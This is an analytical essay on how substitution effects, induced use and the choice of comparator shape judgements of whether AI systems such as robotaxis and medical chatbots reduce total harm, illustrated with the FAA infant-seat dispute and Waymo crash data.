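# Substitution effects when judging whether a deployed AI system reduces harm

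## Per-use risk, total harm and the alternative that is displaced

When people take up a new product or service, they usually stop doing something else. In safety analysis, a substitution effect is the part of a product's effect on harm that comes from this change. It matters for AI systems because many of their users would not otherwise have gone to the person the system is naturally compared with, such as a human driver for a robotaxi or a doctor for a medical chatbot. Some robotaxi passengers would have taken a train, and some people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would have asked nobody. A system can therefore be safer per use than the person it is compared with and still increase total harm. A mediocre system can also reduce total harm if it mostly replaces something worse.

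A version of this problem has divided US transport agencies since the 1990s, when they began arguing about whether infants on aircraft should have their own safety seats. The numbers in that case are simple enough to show how the reasoning works.

### Child safety seats on US flights

In the United States, a child under two may fly free on an adult's lap. All sides agree that a child seat strapped into an aircraft seat is safer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, first recommended in 1990 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make child seats compulsory. But a child in a seat needs a ticket, and some families might drive instead of paying for it, which is more dangerous over most distances.

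In a 1995 report to Congress, the FAA estimated that compulsory child seats on planes would prevent at most 5 infant deaths in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths, because about 20 percent of families would drive instead. The NTSB replied that the FAA had overestimated how many families would switch.

In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families could switch before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented, rather than trying to predict how many would.

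They first estimated how many lives seats could save. Children under two made about 6.5 million boardings a year on US airlines, and the average risk of death was 27.7 per 100 million boardings. About 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, and they assumed that a seat could help only in those crashes. They also assumed that in such a crash, a child in a seat has half the risk of other passengers, and a child on a lap has 2.5 times the risk of a child in a seat. These inputs give about 0.4 deaths prevented a year nationwide. Other assumptions about the two relative risks gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6.

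For the added road risk, the study assumed that a switching family would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it gave up. It took the national road death rate of 1.5 per 100 million vehicle miles and raised it by half, since a family car carries more people than the average car. It then multiplied the result by 0.3 because these drivers would be about 30 years old, sober and often on rural interstates. Those inputs imply about 2 road deaths for every million infant boardings that families give up, compared with about 0.8 deaths if the same families had flown in parties of three. If every family switched, the net increase would be between seven and eight deaths a year. The 0.4 lives that seats save are a little over 5 percent of that, so the study concludes that the rule causes more deaths than it prevents if over 5.4 percent of families switch.

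The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to about 13 percent at 200 miles of driving per boarding, and falls to about 1 percent if the parents drive no more safely than the average motorist. For flights shorter than 135 miles, driving is safer, so switching to the car saves lives. Newman and colleagues settled on a range of about 5 to 10 percent and thought a threshold above 15 percent unlikely.

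In August 2005 the FAA decided not to require child safety seats on aircraft. Its administrator, Marion Blakey, argued that the cost of extra tickets would lead some families to drive instead, putting too many of them at risk. In *FAA Decides Not to Mandate Use of Child Safety Seats on Aircraft* (2005), a commentary that quotes the announcement, Shackelford objected that the agency had shown driving to be more dangerous than flying but had offered no evidence that a mandate would make families drive. The objection was fair, and the FAA never fully answered it. In its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the agency assumed that a third of families would switch to driving on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 miles or more. At these rates, about 14 percent of families flying with infants would switch, resulting in 72 additional deaths over ten years. The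 agency inferred the rates, rather than observing them, from a 45 percent rise in the average party's fare and the share of travellers who already drive at each distance.

The missing evidence matters less than it did in 2003. Airline crashes had become so rare that the FAA, in the same update, expected seats to save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years. It counted three preventable infant deaths in 32 years, the last in 1994. If 14 percent of families switching to driving causes 72 deaths in a decade, then 0.2 percent, or one family in 500, causes about one death and cancels the benefit. A critic can doubt the 14 percent and still find it hard to believe that fewer than one family in 500 would drive to avoid the price of another ticket.

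The rule has not changed since. In January 2024 an Alaska Airlines jet lost a door plug in flight while carrying three infants on adults' laps, none of whom was injured. An FAA spokesperson told CNN (2025) that the agency still feared a mandate would lead more parents to drive. The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), criticised the FAA's reliance on voluntary use of child seats and again called for a study of how caregivers decide whether to use them. In the blog post *Allow Carriers on Planes*, Kaufman (2026) praised the FAA's position as an example of rulemaking that takes everything into account.

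### Terms

The case is easiest to describe in general terms if we treat the free place on a parent's lap as the system being assessed and ask what its users would do if airlines could not offer it.

*Per-use risk* is the expected harm from one use of a system, in a stated unit such as a vehicle mile, a trip or a consultation. The choice of unit can change which option appears safer. A flight's risk depends little on its length, while a drive's risk grows with every mile, so whether flying is safer than driving depends on the length of the journey.

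*Total harm* is the sum of harm to everyone affected in a given population and period, including people who are not users. In the child-seat case, most of the people at risk on the road are not infants. The FAA's count includes the parents and any other children in the car, with a small allowance for pedestrians and cyclists.

The *displaced alternative* is what a user would have done without the system, including doing nothing. For a lap flight, the alternatives include taking the same flight with the child in a paid seat, driving, and not making the trip. The *displacement share* is the fraction of a system's uses that replace a given alternative, so the FAA's 2011 assumption amounts to a displacement share of about 14 percent for driving. The threshold Newman and colleagues calculated is a *break-even share*, the displacement share from riskier alternatives at which the system leaves total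 harm unchanged.

*Induced use* is use by someone who would otherwise not have acted, so it replaces no other service. A holiday that a family takes only because the baby flies free is induced use. Staying at home carries no travel risk, so the trip adds its whole risk to the total. But for someone with the early signs of a stroke, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option, and a service that induces that person to act can prevent harm even if its advice is far from perfect.

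A lap flight has a higher per-use risk than a flight in a child seat, but on the 2003 figures it lowers total harm if more than about 5 percent of the families would otherwise drive, and raises it if fewer would. A flight with the child in a seat is safer than a 300-mile drive, but it would still add to total harm if most of the families aboard would otherwise have stayed at home.

A *comparator* is the alternative, or mix of alternatives, against which an evaluation measures the system. Much of the disagreement between the two agencies is about comparators. The NTSB compares a child on a lap with a belted adult on the same aircraft, and concludes that the child is less safe. The FAA compares the present rule with the mix of flights and drives that would follow a mandate. Both comparisons are sound, but they answer different questions, and the FAA uses both. In a rule it published the day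 after announcing its 2005 decision, the FAA (2005) wrote that approved seats markedly improve the safety of a child who would otherwise sit unrestrained on a parent's lap. In *Flying with Children*, its current advice to parents, the FAA strongly urges them to buy the child a ticket.

A *substitute* is used instead of another service, and a *complement* is used alongside it. A car is a substitute for a plane when a family drives the whole way, but a complement when they drive to the airport. To separate the two, Newman and colleagues counted only the net increase in driving, which is the distance to the destination minus the distance to the airport. If evaluators mistake a complement for a substitute, they credit the AI system with removing a risk that its users still face.

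### Risk-risk trade-offs

Policy analysts use the term "risk trade-off" when protecting against one danger introduces another. Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* collects case studies of these trade-offs, including bans on dangerous chemicals that led to the use of riskier substitutes. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) uses "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for the danger it introduces.

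Substitution is only one source of countervailing risk. According to figures Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by early 1997. Those children died from the device itself, not from any change in how people travelled. Wiener also explains why the displaced alternative matters. In response to critics who point to the workers who die cleaning up toxic waste, he argues that the risk to count is the difference between the danger of the clean-up and the danger those workers would have faced in other jobs.

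Wiener thinks regulation has almost surely helped more than it has hurt, and he does not use such cases to argue against it. He recommends looking for "risk-superior" options that reduce both dangers. One candidate in the child-seat dispute is a scheme the FAA modelled, in which a parent could put a child seat in an adjacent place at no charge if it was empty. According to Newman and colleagues, the agency found this far superior to a mandate. Because the scheme adds nothing to the fare, it gives families no reason to switch to driving, but it does not help when the flight is full.

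### Four effects that resemble substitution

Risk compensation means that users take more risks because they feel safer, as when a cyclist buys a helmet and then rides faster. She still makes the same journey by the same means, but her faster riding changes the per-use risk of cycling with a helmet. If the helmet had persuaded her to cycle instead of taking the bus, that would have been substitution.

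A rise in volume can increase total harm even if nobody changes how they choose to travel. The FAA forecast in 2011 that US airlines would carry an average of 787 million domestic passengers a year over the following decade, up from 675.5 million in 2010. At a constant risk per passenger, deaths would rise by about a sixth. If the growth comes from a larger and richer population, the increase in deaths has nothing to do with how safe flying is relative to driving. Induced use also adds trips, but the system itself causes them. Counting trips cannot distinguish induced use from growth that would have happened anyway.

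Simpson's paradox is a reversal that can appear when an analyst pools groups of different composition. Suppose car model A has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities, while model B has 2 and 5. Model A is safer on both kinds of road. But if A does 90% of its miles in cities and B does 90% on motorways, the pooled rates are 3.7 for A and 2.3 for B, and A looks worse. The analyst can correct this by comparing the models on each kind of road, because the records include road type. Regrouping the records of an AI system's use will not reveal a substitution effect, because they do not normally include what users would otherwise have done.

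The last of the four is harm to one individual compared with what would have happened to the same person under a different action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 in 100 patients live, but the second kills about 10 in 100 who would have recovered without treatment, while the first kills nobody. The paper counts only the second as harmful because it compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment.

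Total harm, as defined here, is the same for both treatments. Total harm and harm to an individual are measured against the same counterfactual, but they can lead to different judgements of one policy, as the child seat example shows. Allowing babies to fly on laps may well save lives on balance. But in the Denver crash of November 1987, a baby on a lap died while the mother survived, and the FAA lists that death among the three that a child seat could have prevented. That child was harmed even if the policy saves lives overall, though the death is not enough to determine which rule leads to fewer deaths.

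### What a test of outputs leaves out

An evaluation that scores only an AI system's outputs can help estimate per-use risk, but it doesn't measure what each user would have done without the system. A system with the same scores could therefore increase total harm in one population and reduce it in another.

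## When a safer system raises total harm

The threshold in the child-seat dispute is one case of a general condition. To apply the condition to another system, an evaluator needs the system's per-use risk, each alternative's displacement share, and the risk users would have run with each alternative.

### The change in harm per use

Let r_A be the system's per-use risk. Number the alternatives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let s_j be the displacement share of alternative j and r_j its risk. Every user would have done something without the system, even if that something is nothing, so the shares add up to 1. If a quarter of users would have driven and the rest would have taken a train, the expected harm without the system is a quarter of the risk of driving plus three quarters of the risk of the train. In general it is the sum of each share times its risk, or Σ s_j r_j. The system's effect is the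 difference:

> change in harm per use = r_A − Σ s_j r_j

If the result is positive, the system raises total harm, and multiplying by the number of uses gives the size of the rise.

The risks must be measured in the same unit, and the natural unit is the task the user wanted done, such as a journey or the treatment of a symptom. A robotaxi that drives two miles to collect a passenger for a one-mile ride exposes other people to three miles of driving, so r_A should include the risk from all three miles.

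The sum includes the risk of doing nothing, which is zero for a trip not taken but may be high for an untreated illness. If an evaluator always assumes that doing nothing carries no risk, a medical chatbot will look worse than it is. Leaving out the option of doing nothing is also a mistake, because it makes a cheap taxi service look better than it is by ignoring trips that people would not otherwise have taken. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered* (2026), a paper on the wider effects of AI, recommends comparing models with "no-AI baselines" as well as with the best existing models.

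Other fields have used similar accounting for decades. In road safety, Kulmala's *Ex-ante assessment of the safety effects of intelligent transport systems* argued that an assessment must cover how much people travel as well as how often they crash and how badly. In tobacco policy, the Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) calculated total harm as harm per use times uses per user times the number of users. It warned that these factors are not independent, because people who think a product is less harmful may take it up, use more of it or put off quitting. The formula gives the harm from one product, so to find the product's effect we still have to subtract the harm from whatever its users would have done instead.

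The calculation also ranks several systems consistently, because it gives each one a single figure for total expected harm. Counterfactual harm, the measure of harm to individuals that Richens and colleagues proposed, does not always do so. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. A regulator who compared these treatments in pairs could not identify the least harmful one.

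### The break-even share

Suppose a risky alternative causes 10 harms per 100,000 uses, an AI system causes 4, and a safer alternative causes 1. People usually compare the AI with the risky alternative, so they describe the AI as 60 percent safer.

If a share p of the AI's uses replace the risky alternative and the rest replace the safer one, the harm displaced is p × r_risky + (1 − p) × r_safe. Setting this equal to r_A and solving for p gives the break-even share:

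> break-even share = (r_A − r_safe) / (r_risky − r_safe) = (4 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 1/3

The AI reduces total harm only if more than a third of its uses replace the risky alternative.

| Share of uses replacing the risky alternative | Harms displaced per 100,000 uses | Change in harms per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | +3 |
| 25% | 3.25 | +0.75 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 10 | −6 |

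At 25 percent, the AI adds 0.75 harms per 100,000 uses, even though it is 60 percent safer than the usual comparator in every row of the table.

The same numbers can also describe a system that reduces total harm but looks harmful in the usual comparison. Suppose the AI is a medical chatbot, the safer alternative is seeing a doctor, and the riskier one is ignoring the symptom. The chatbot causes four times as much harm per use as seeing a doctor, which is the usual comparator. But if half of its users would otherwise have ignored their symptoms, it prevents 1.5 harms per 100,000 uses.

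With more than two alternatives, r_safe becomes the average risk of the options other than the risky one, weighted by how many users each would have had. If all of those users would have stayed at home at no risk, r_safe is zero and the break-even share is r_A divided by r_risky, which here is 40 percent. So to avoid raising total harm, a system that is 60 percent safer than driving must draw at least 40 percent of its trips from driving if the rest are trips nobody would otherwise have made.

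A system that reduces harm may get little credit for it. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) invent an example in which radiologists use AI to read scans. In every 1,000 patients, the AI leads them to find 25 cancers they would have missed alone and to miss 10 they would have found. Because hospitals review missed cancers far more often than correct diagnoses, Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80 percent of the AI's misses to the AI, but only 1 percent of its discoveries. The hospital would learn of about eight cancers missed because of the AI and usually of none found because of it. With assumed penalties for blame and lawsuits added, the hospital does better without the AI, although its patients do worse.

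### When use grows

A system can also raise total harm without drawing anyone away from a safer service, if people use it more than they used the thing it replaces. Suppose that automated cars replace all human driving and people then travel more, so that every 100 miles becomes 100 × (1 + g). A fraction 1/(1 + g) of the new miles replaces human driving, and the rest is induced use, with no road risk displaced. Total harm falls only if the risk per mile falls by more than

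> 1 − 1/(1 + g)

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg CityLab article, gives an example in which automated cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers but increase driving by 30 percent. Crashes then rise by 4 percent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. With that much extra driving, the cars would have to be at least 23 percent safer to keep crashes from rising.

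Zipper adds that the effect would be larger if people switched from public transport, which is very safe. This is true if their trips come on top of the 30 percent. If the 30 percent already includes those trips, total harm rises by slightly less than in his example, because a train journey carries a small risk and staying at home carries none.

Tobacco researchers call the point at which growth in use cancels an improvement in safety the risk/use equilibrium. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* gives the multiple of use at that point as 100/(100 − X), where X is the percentage reduction in danger. If one product kills all of its 100 users and another is 90 percent less dangerous, the second would need 1,000 users to kill as many people. For a car that is 20 percent safer, the multiple is 1.25, so Zipper's 30 percent growth slightly raises the total.

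Zipper chose his figures to illustrate the point, and the available estimates are more favourable to automated cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per vehicle mile than human drivers in four cities. Miles driven would have to more than triple to cancel that reduction.

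Forecasts of growth are much lower. Streetsblog USA's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026) reports on a University of Texas at Arlington meta-analysis of 26 studies, which predicts about 6 percent more vehicle miles if US cities make a major shift to automated vehicles. To offset that increase, cars would need to be only 5.7 percent safer per mile. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) put the increase in an average household's travel between 2 and 47 percent. Even with a 47 percent increase in travel, total crashes would fall by more than half if all cars matched the IIHS rate.

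The evidence for the growth itself is weak. Riggs objects in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* that simulations dominate the literature behind the Arlington estimate. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) offers some evidence from partly automated cars, whose drivers reported more miles than similar drivers without features such as automatic braking. But people who expect to drive a lot may be more likely to buy a car with those features, so the features may not have caused the difference.

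Forecasts like these are easy to misapply to a small fleet, because g measures growth relative to the driving that the fleet replaces, not to all driving in the city. If robotaxis replace 5 of every 100 miles of human driving and total driving rises to 106 miles, the robotaxis drive 11 miles where people used to drive 5. In that case g is 1.2, and the robotaxis must be about 55 percent safer per mile to avoid raising total harm, even though driving in the city has grown by only 6 percent.

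Deadheading, or driving without a passenger, also raises g. Zipper reports that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without a passenger. A robotaxi that replaces a private car trip therefore drives about two miles for each mile it replaces, so it has to be at least 50 percent safer per mile to avoid raising total harm. The requirement is lower if it replaces a human-driven taxi, which also drives empty between fares.

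### Who switches

The people who switch to a new service are rarely a random sample, so r_j has to be the risk that those people would have run if they hadn't switched. So far each alternative has had one risk, which treats everyone who gave up driving as an average driver.

A small number of drunk drivers can change the result. In the case where 25 percent of uses replace the risky alternative, suppose the figure of 10 harms per 100,000 trips is the risk with a sober driver. A study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that drivers with a breath alcohol level of 0.15 had 12 times the crash risk of sober drivers. If harm rises in proportion to crashes, such a driver causes 120 harms per 100,000 trips. If 3 in every 100 displaced drivers would have been that drunk, their group's average risk rises from 10 to 13.3, the harm displaced per 100,000 uses rises from 3.25 to about 4.08,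 and the AI no longer increases total harm. People who would have driven that drunk make up fewer than 1 in 100 of the AI's users. If they would have been only at the US legal limit of 0.08, where the study found about four times the risk, just over 10 in 100 displaced drivers would have to be drunk for total harm to fall.

*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) found that more Uber trips in an area were associated with fewer road deaths, mainly at night and on weekends, when drunk driving is most common. The estimated effect between 8 am and 5 pm was close to zero. Other researchers dispute whether ride-hailing reduces deaths overall, but this timing is what we would expect if the effect depends mostly on a small group of dangerous drivers.

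Selection can also work the other way. The Institute of Medicine cites a finding that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing seat belts when a law requires it. If careful drivers switch to robotaxis and reckless ones keep driving, using average crash rates will overstate the benefit. Suppose 40 percent of the AI's uses replace driving. If the people who switch have the average driving risk of 10 harms per 100,000 uses, the AI prevents 0.6 harms per 100,000 uses. If they are careful drivers with a risk of 7, the AI adds 0.6 harms per 100,000 uses.

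The system's own risk may also differ between groups. A robotaxi drives about the same whether its passenger is drunk or sober, but a serious illness makes wrong medical advice dangerous as well as doing nothing. In that case, an evaluator should estimate the system's risk separately for users who would have seen a doctor and those who would have done nothing, subtract each group's displaced risk, and weight the differences by the displacement shares. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit a chatbot with helping seriously ill people while using an error rate measured mostly on people with colds.

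### The argument from substitution

People who doubt that a safer system will reduce harm often leave part of their argument unstated. In full, it has four premises:

1. The system has a lower per-use risk than its usual comparator.
2. Some of its users would otherwise have done something safer.
3. The average risk of what users would have done, weighted by displacement share, is below the system's own risk.
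4. No gain elsewhere offsets the added harm.

If all four claims are true, the system raises total harm despite its good record. This conclusion depends mostly on the claim about the weighted average. If that average is below the system's risk, some users must have come from safer options. But some users can come from safer options without bringing the average below the system's risk, so showing only that some robotaxi passengers used to take the bus does not show that harm will rise.

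Assuming that the system is less risky per use than its usual comparator favors the system's supporters. Like-for-like records might disprove this assumption, but that would hardly help the case for the system. If the system is no safer than the comparator, it can reduce harm only by replacing something worse, or by replacing the comparator for people who are unusually dangerous when they use the comparator.

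Much of the public argument about robotaxis has concerned this concession. In a reply to Zipper, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* put the reduction in serious crashes at 80 to 90 percent. It granted in a footnote that robotaxis might draw people off trains, which are safer, but treated this as a separate question from Waymo's safety. One reader commented that Waymo is a service rather than a car, so its effect on bus and car use is part of its safety record. The two questions are separate when measuring risk per use, but a measure of total harm has to include the changes in travel that the reader described.

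A defender of the system only needs to show that the displacement share from riskier options is above the break-even share, or that the people who switch were dangerous enough to make up the difference. Defeating the second premise would require showing that almost nobody came to the system from a safer option, which is hard for any popular service and is not necessary.

Neither side of the robotaxi debate has done this with the arguments above. Zipper's percentages are hypothetical. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, a Waymo policy manager said the company could reduce crashes by getting people out of their own cars, but the company offered no proof that it was doing so. Surveys of what passengers would otherwise have done, which a later section covers, are more useful here than more crash statistics.

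A plausible mechanism is not enough to show that a safer system raises total harm. According to the Institute of Medicine, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving so much less carefully that the benefit disappeared. Later studies refuted this conclusion. People did speed more, but injuries and deaths still fell. The mechanism in this case was risk compensation, but the same reasoning applies to substitution.

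Evidence that a system benefits people who don't use it could refute the fourth premise. If patients with minor complaints turn to a chatbot, other patients may see a doctor sooner, and a study of only the chatbot's users would not measure this improvement. The evidence would have to show that harm to those other patients fell by more than harm to users rose. Similarly, a service that raises harm in its first years might reduce it later by becoming safer or by drawing more people out of their cars. Anyone who relies on a later benefit has to estimate its size and count the harm done in the meantime.

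### The value of induced use

Even if total harm rises, the outcome may not be worse, because people take induced trips to get to places they want to go. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, lists rides for people who cannot drive as a possible advantage of automated driving. Streetsblog USA, though worried about traffic, lists better access for older people, children and people with disabilities who lack reliable public transport nearby. The formula counts only harm, so by that measure alone the best policy would be no travel at all. If a blind woman takes a robotaxi to visit a friend instead of staying at home, the formula includes the added risk but not the value of the visit.

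Economists can compare a service's benefits with the deaths it causes by valuing both in dollars. Anderson and Davis estimate that Uber rides in most of the United States in 2019 were worth about $3.5 billion more to passengers than they paid. They value each life saved at $10.9 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. At that value, the passengers' gain would offset about 320 deaths a year if Uber caused deaths rather than preventing them. The $3.5 billion is uncertain because it relies on how Uber riders in Cairo responded to discounts. If American riders were half as sensitive to price, the gain would be about $8 billion. Both figures include rides that replaced another form of transport, so neither measures the value of induced trips alone.

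The objection is strongest when the people who gain from induced use also bear its risks and understand them. An adult who accepts a small risk to see a friend has made a reasonable choice, and it is hard to see why a regulator should count it as a failure. But car crashes also kill people outside the car. Using rough assumptions about who dies in crashes involving drunk drivers, Anderson and Davis attribute 43 percent of the lives that Uber saves to people who would not have been in the drunk driver's car. When an induced trip adds danger, pedestrians and other motorists bear part of it without benefiting from the trip. Someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice bears most of the risk personally, but may not know how often the advice is wrong.

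The value of induced use can justify allowing a system that adds to total harm, but it is not evidence that the system reduces harm. A company that advertises its service as a safety measure still has to show that the service displaces more risk than it adds.

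## Robotaxi crash records: safer per mile than which drivers?

Researchers know much more about how often robotaxis crash than about how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver and its competitors publish little or nothing. Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than the average local driver, but their advantage over the drivers they replace also depends on who those drivers are and how far the robotaxis travel empty.

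### Two crash records

The 68 percent reduction that the IIHS announced comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by its researchers. The study's main difficulty was that companies and people report different crashes. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any physical contact involving an automated car. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many do not report even those crashes. A simple count would therefore include a robotaxi's scratched bumper but not a human driver's.

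The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the incident did not count as a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22 percent). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

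Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
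|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure depends on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The small gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, but police records there probably miss many minor crashes. More than half of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, where drivers must report damage above $300. Counting only injury crashes, Waymo had 76 percent fewer than human drivers in San Francisco, although it had only five there.

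The study could not exactly match the roads used by Waymo and by human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because the mileage data are not broken down by speed limit.

Waymo's own safety data cover far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

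To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles and dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. It then raises the injury crash rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Finally, it weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because crashes are more common on dense city streets.

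Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent. The choice of area can change the human figure more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. The correction explains only a small part of that difference. Weighting by place seems right for a study of substitution, since most passengers would have travelled through the same streets anyway. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 47 percent lower than the uncorrected 1.27.

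Both records compare Waymo with actual drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. They therefore estimate the effect of replacing a mile of average local driving with a mile of Waymo driving. They do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver or with a professional.

### Professional drivers

Waymo gives two reasons for using all local drivers as its benchmark. First, researchers usually judge a new vehicle technology, such as automatic emergency braking, by how much it improves on the status quo. Second, according to Waymo, no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so nobody could check a benchmark based on those drivers. The second reason is practical, and it leaves the robotaxis without a comparison to ride-hailing drivers, even though Waymo itself describes its service as comparable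 to human ride-hailing.

In July 2026, Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns to reduce driving, published *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* with a research program at Hunter College. They argued that robotaxis would replace professional drivers, whom they called 14 times safer than the city's average driver. They found that Waymo had about 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death.

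The claims about serious crashes came from a mismatch in definitions. For all drivers, the report counted a broad class of serious injuries that included concussions and fractures. For professionals, it used the city taxi regulator's count of critical injuries, which are life-threatening or likely to cause long-term impairment. An opinion article in City Journal pointed out that all drivers had about 13 crashes with a serious injury or death for every fatal crash, while professionals had 16 for 15 fatal crashes. If professionals had the same ratio as all drivers, they would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs.

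The researchers soon retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Their revised report, described in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's professional drivers and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure means Waymo had 13 percent as many such crashes, almost exactly the one-eighth that City Journal had estimated.

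Open Plans still describes professional drivers as safer than everyday drivers in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, its summary of the revised report. The injury data in the original report are weak evidence for the opposite. According to City Journal, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New York drivers, and yellow taxi drivers had even more. Stricter reporting rules for professionals could account for some of the difference. The groups were about equal on fatal crashes.

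Waymo has not carried passengers in New York, so all these figures compare different cities as well as different drivers. A benchmark from one of Waymo's own cities would be better. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (UMTRI, 2023) describes a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco by the University of Michigan's transport institute and the now-closed robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that, over 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, the drivers had 64.9 crashes of any size per million miles, of which about 12 were hard enough to carry a meaningful risk of injury.

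The study did not record ordinary drivers, so it cannot be used to judge whether professionals are safer than they are, but it does allow a rough comparison with Waymo. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo disclosed 201 collisions to California regulators for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact however minor. That is less than a tenth of the ride-hailing drivers' rate. The years differ, and Waymo's miles include Los Angeles and some freeways, but these differences would have to have a very large effect to account for the gap.

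Newer cars do not seem to explain Waymo's record either. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

To match Waymo's injury-crash rate, professionals would have to crash 5.6 times less often than average drivers on the same streets. Since the retraction, there is no evidence in the data discussed here that they do. Waymo's advantage may still be smaller when it is compared with a more professional group of drivers, as in the revised New York figure of 62 percent, compared with Waymo's own 82 percent.

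### Deaths

Deaths are too rare to support the same confidence. In January 2026, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that month that Waymo's death rate per mile was higher than the US average of about one per 80 million miles. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Trent Victor, who leads Waymo's safety research, agreed that the company had not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

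Waymo's driving did not obviously cause either crash. In *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026), Miller describes the one in San Francisco, where a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars and pushed one into an empty Waymo. In the other, according to City Journal, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist.

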